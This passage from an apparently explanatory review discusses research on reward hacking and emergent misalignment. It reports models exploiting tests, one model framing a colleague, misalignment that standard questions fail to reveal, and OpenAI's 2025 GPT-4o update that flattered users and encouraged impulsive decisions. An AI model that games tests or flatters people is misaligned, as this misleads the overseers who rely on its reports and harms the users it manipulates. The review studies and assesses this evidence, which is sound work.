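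Other results are less consistent. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes an attempt at AISI to reproduce Anthropic's findings with four open models. All four learned the exploits when their instructions described them, but even the most misaligned misbehaved in only 4.0% to 6.4% of tests on average. When the models learned about the exploits from documents instead, the highest average was 12.8%, mainly because one model framed a colleague in 65% of attempts.

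Golechha and colleagues also found no clear benefit from giving permission. This is weak evidence against the effect, because they tried each wording in only one training run on one small model, whereas Jose and Stastny ran each version of their main experiment five times.

Permitting bad behaviour during training may also leave problems that ordinary tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad behaviour, such as telling obvious lies, with instructions that made it seem acceptable. The models behaved well on standard questions but could misbehave when a prompt resembled those instructions, even if the prompt meant the opposite. The effect was weaker when the models learned from their own answers, which is closer to how reinforcement learning works.

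Mixing good examples with the bad ones hid the problem in a similar way. After training on data in which 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. It did so 22.3% of the time when it had to answer in a programming format like that of the insecure code.

### What does an exploit in a test predict about behaviour?

These experiments don't show that a model caught exploiting a test will go on to blackmail people or sabotage research. The researchers rewarded exploits until the models used them almost every time, and this training changed the models. An evaluator who sees an exploit in a test is only observing the model and usually doesn't know how it learned the exploit.

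Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that exploit rates rose after reinforcement learning by 32% to 170%, depending on the pair of models. The average rise was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on other tasks. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the increase came from exploits that had earned rewards in training and how much from the style of reasoning that reinforcement learning encourages. Only the first explanation closely matches the experiments on emergent misalignment.

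The experiments with permission give another reason for caution. Jose and Stastny produced models that used exploits, but only some of these were broadly misaligned. An evaluator who saw only the exploits could not have told which ones were.

An exploited pass is better evidence that a model will use similar exploits again, although the same model's exploit rate can differ greatly between benchmarks, as it did in Scale AI's audit. Exploit rates may also predict behaviour outside tests. GPT-6 Astra had fewer exploits on SWE-bench Pro than GPT-5.6 Sol and fewer serious flags on coding tasks based on real use, but this compares only two models.

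Sometimes the exploit itself causes harm, as in the attack on Hugging Face that Wijk and colleagues investigated. An evaluator can take that harm seriously without a theory of how misalignment spreads.

### User approval and the GPT-4o update

A developer may be wrong to expect that people will keep finding a model useful because it persuades them that its answers are good. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it within days because the model had become too sycophantic, or eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

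Before the full release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company's standard evaluations also generally looked good, though none specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

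The users' approval was not an independent check on the training, because OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then looked at the same kind of rating when it tried the update on users. A model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up would probably do well in that trial whether or not its answers had improved. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the trained models also won more approval without becoming more accurate.

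In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone may enjoy one flattering answer but be worse off after weeks of flattery. A brief trial can't detect this, even if every user rates the answers sincerely.

This is only one case, and OpenAI published no figures from the user trial. The update also combined several changes, so the new reward may not have been the only cause. Sycophantic answers aren't always false, so the case is better evidence about approval in general than about persuasive wrong answers. It also doesn't show that user ratings are useless, and OpenAI still considers them valuable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

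### How strong are the predictions?

Researchers have tested most of the predictions in this table directly, but the link between exploiting a test and wider misconduct is mainly inferred from training experiments.

| Type of success | What it predicts | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pass | The model can do similar tasks when no exploit is available | Fairly strong: Opus 4.6's scores hardly changed when Jain closed the exploits |
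| Clean pass | People will accept some of the work as it is, but less than the score suggests | Fairly strong for the models METR tested, but it used only three projects and older models |
| Exploited pass | The model may be able to do the task without the exploit | Moderate: the measured chance ranges from about one in nine to three in four |
| Exploited pass | The model will use similar exploits when it can | Moderate: rates vary greatly with the task and instructions |
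| Exploited pass | The model will misbehave in other ways | Weak: training on exploits can cause this, but an exploit in a test doesn't reveal its cause |
| Persuasive wrong answer | Similar judges will approve other wrong answers | Moderate: experiments support this, but results depend on the judges and how the model was trained |
| Persuasive wrong answer | Little about whether the model's other answers are correct or useful | Moderate: Wen and colleagues found more approval without more accuracy, and the GPT-4o update is a related case |
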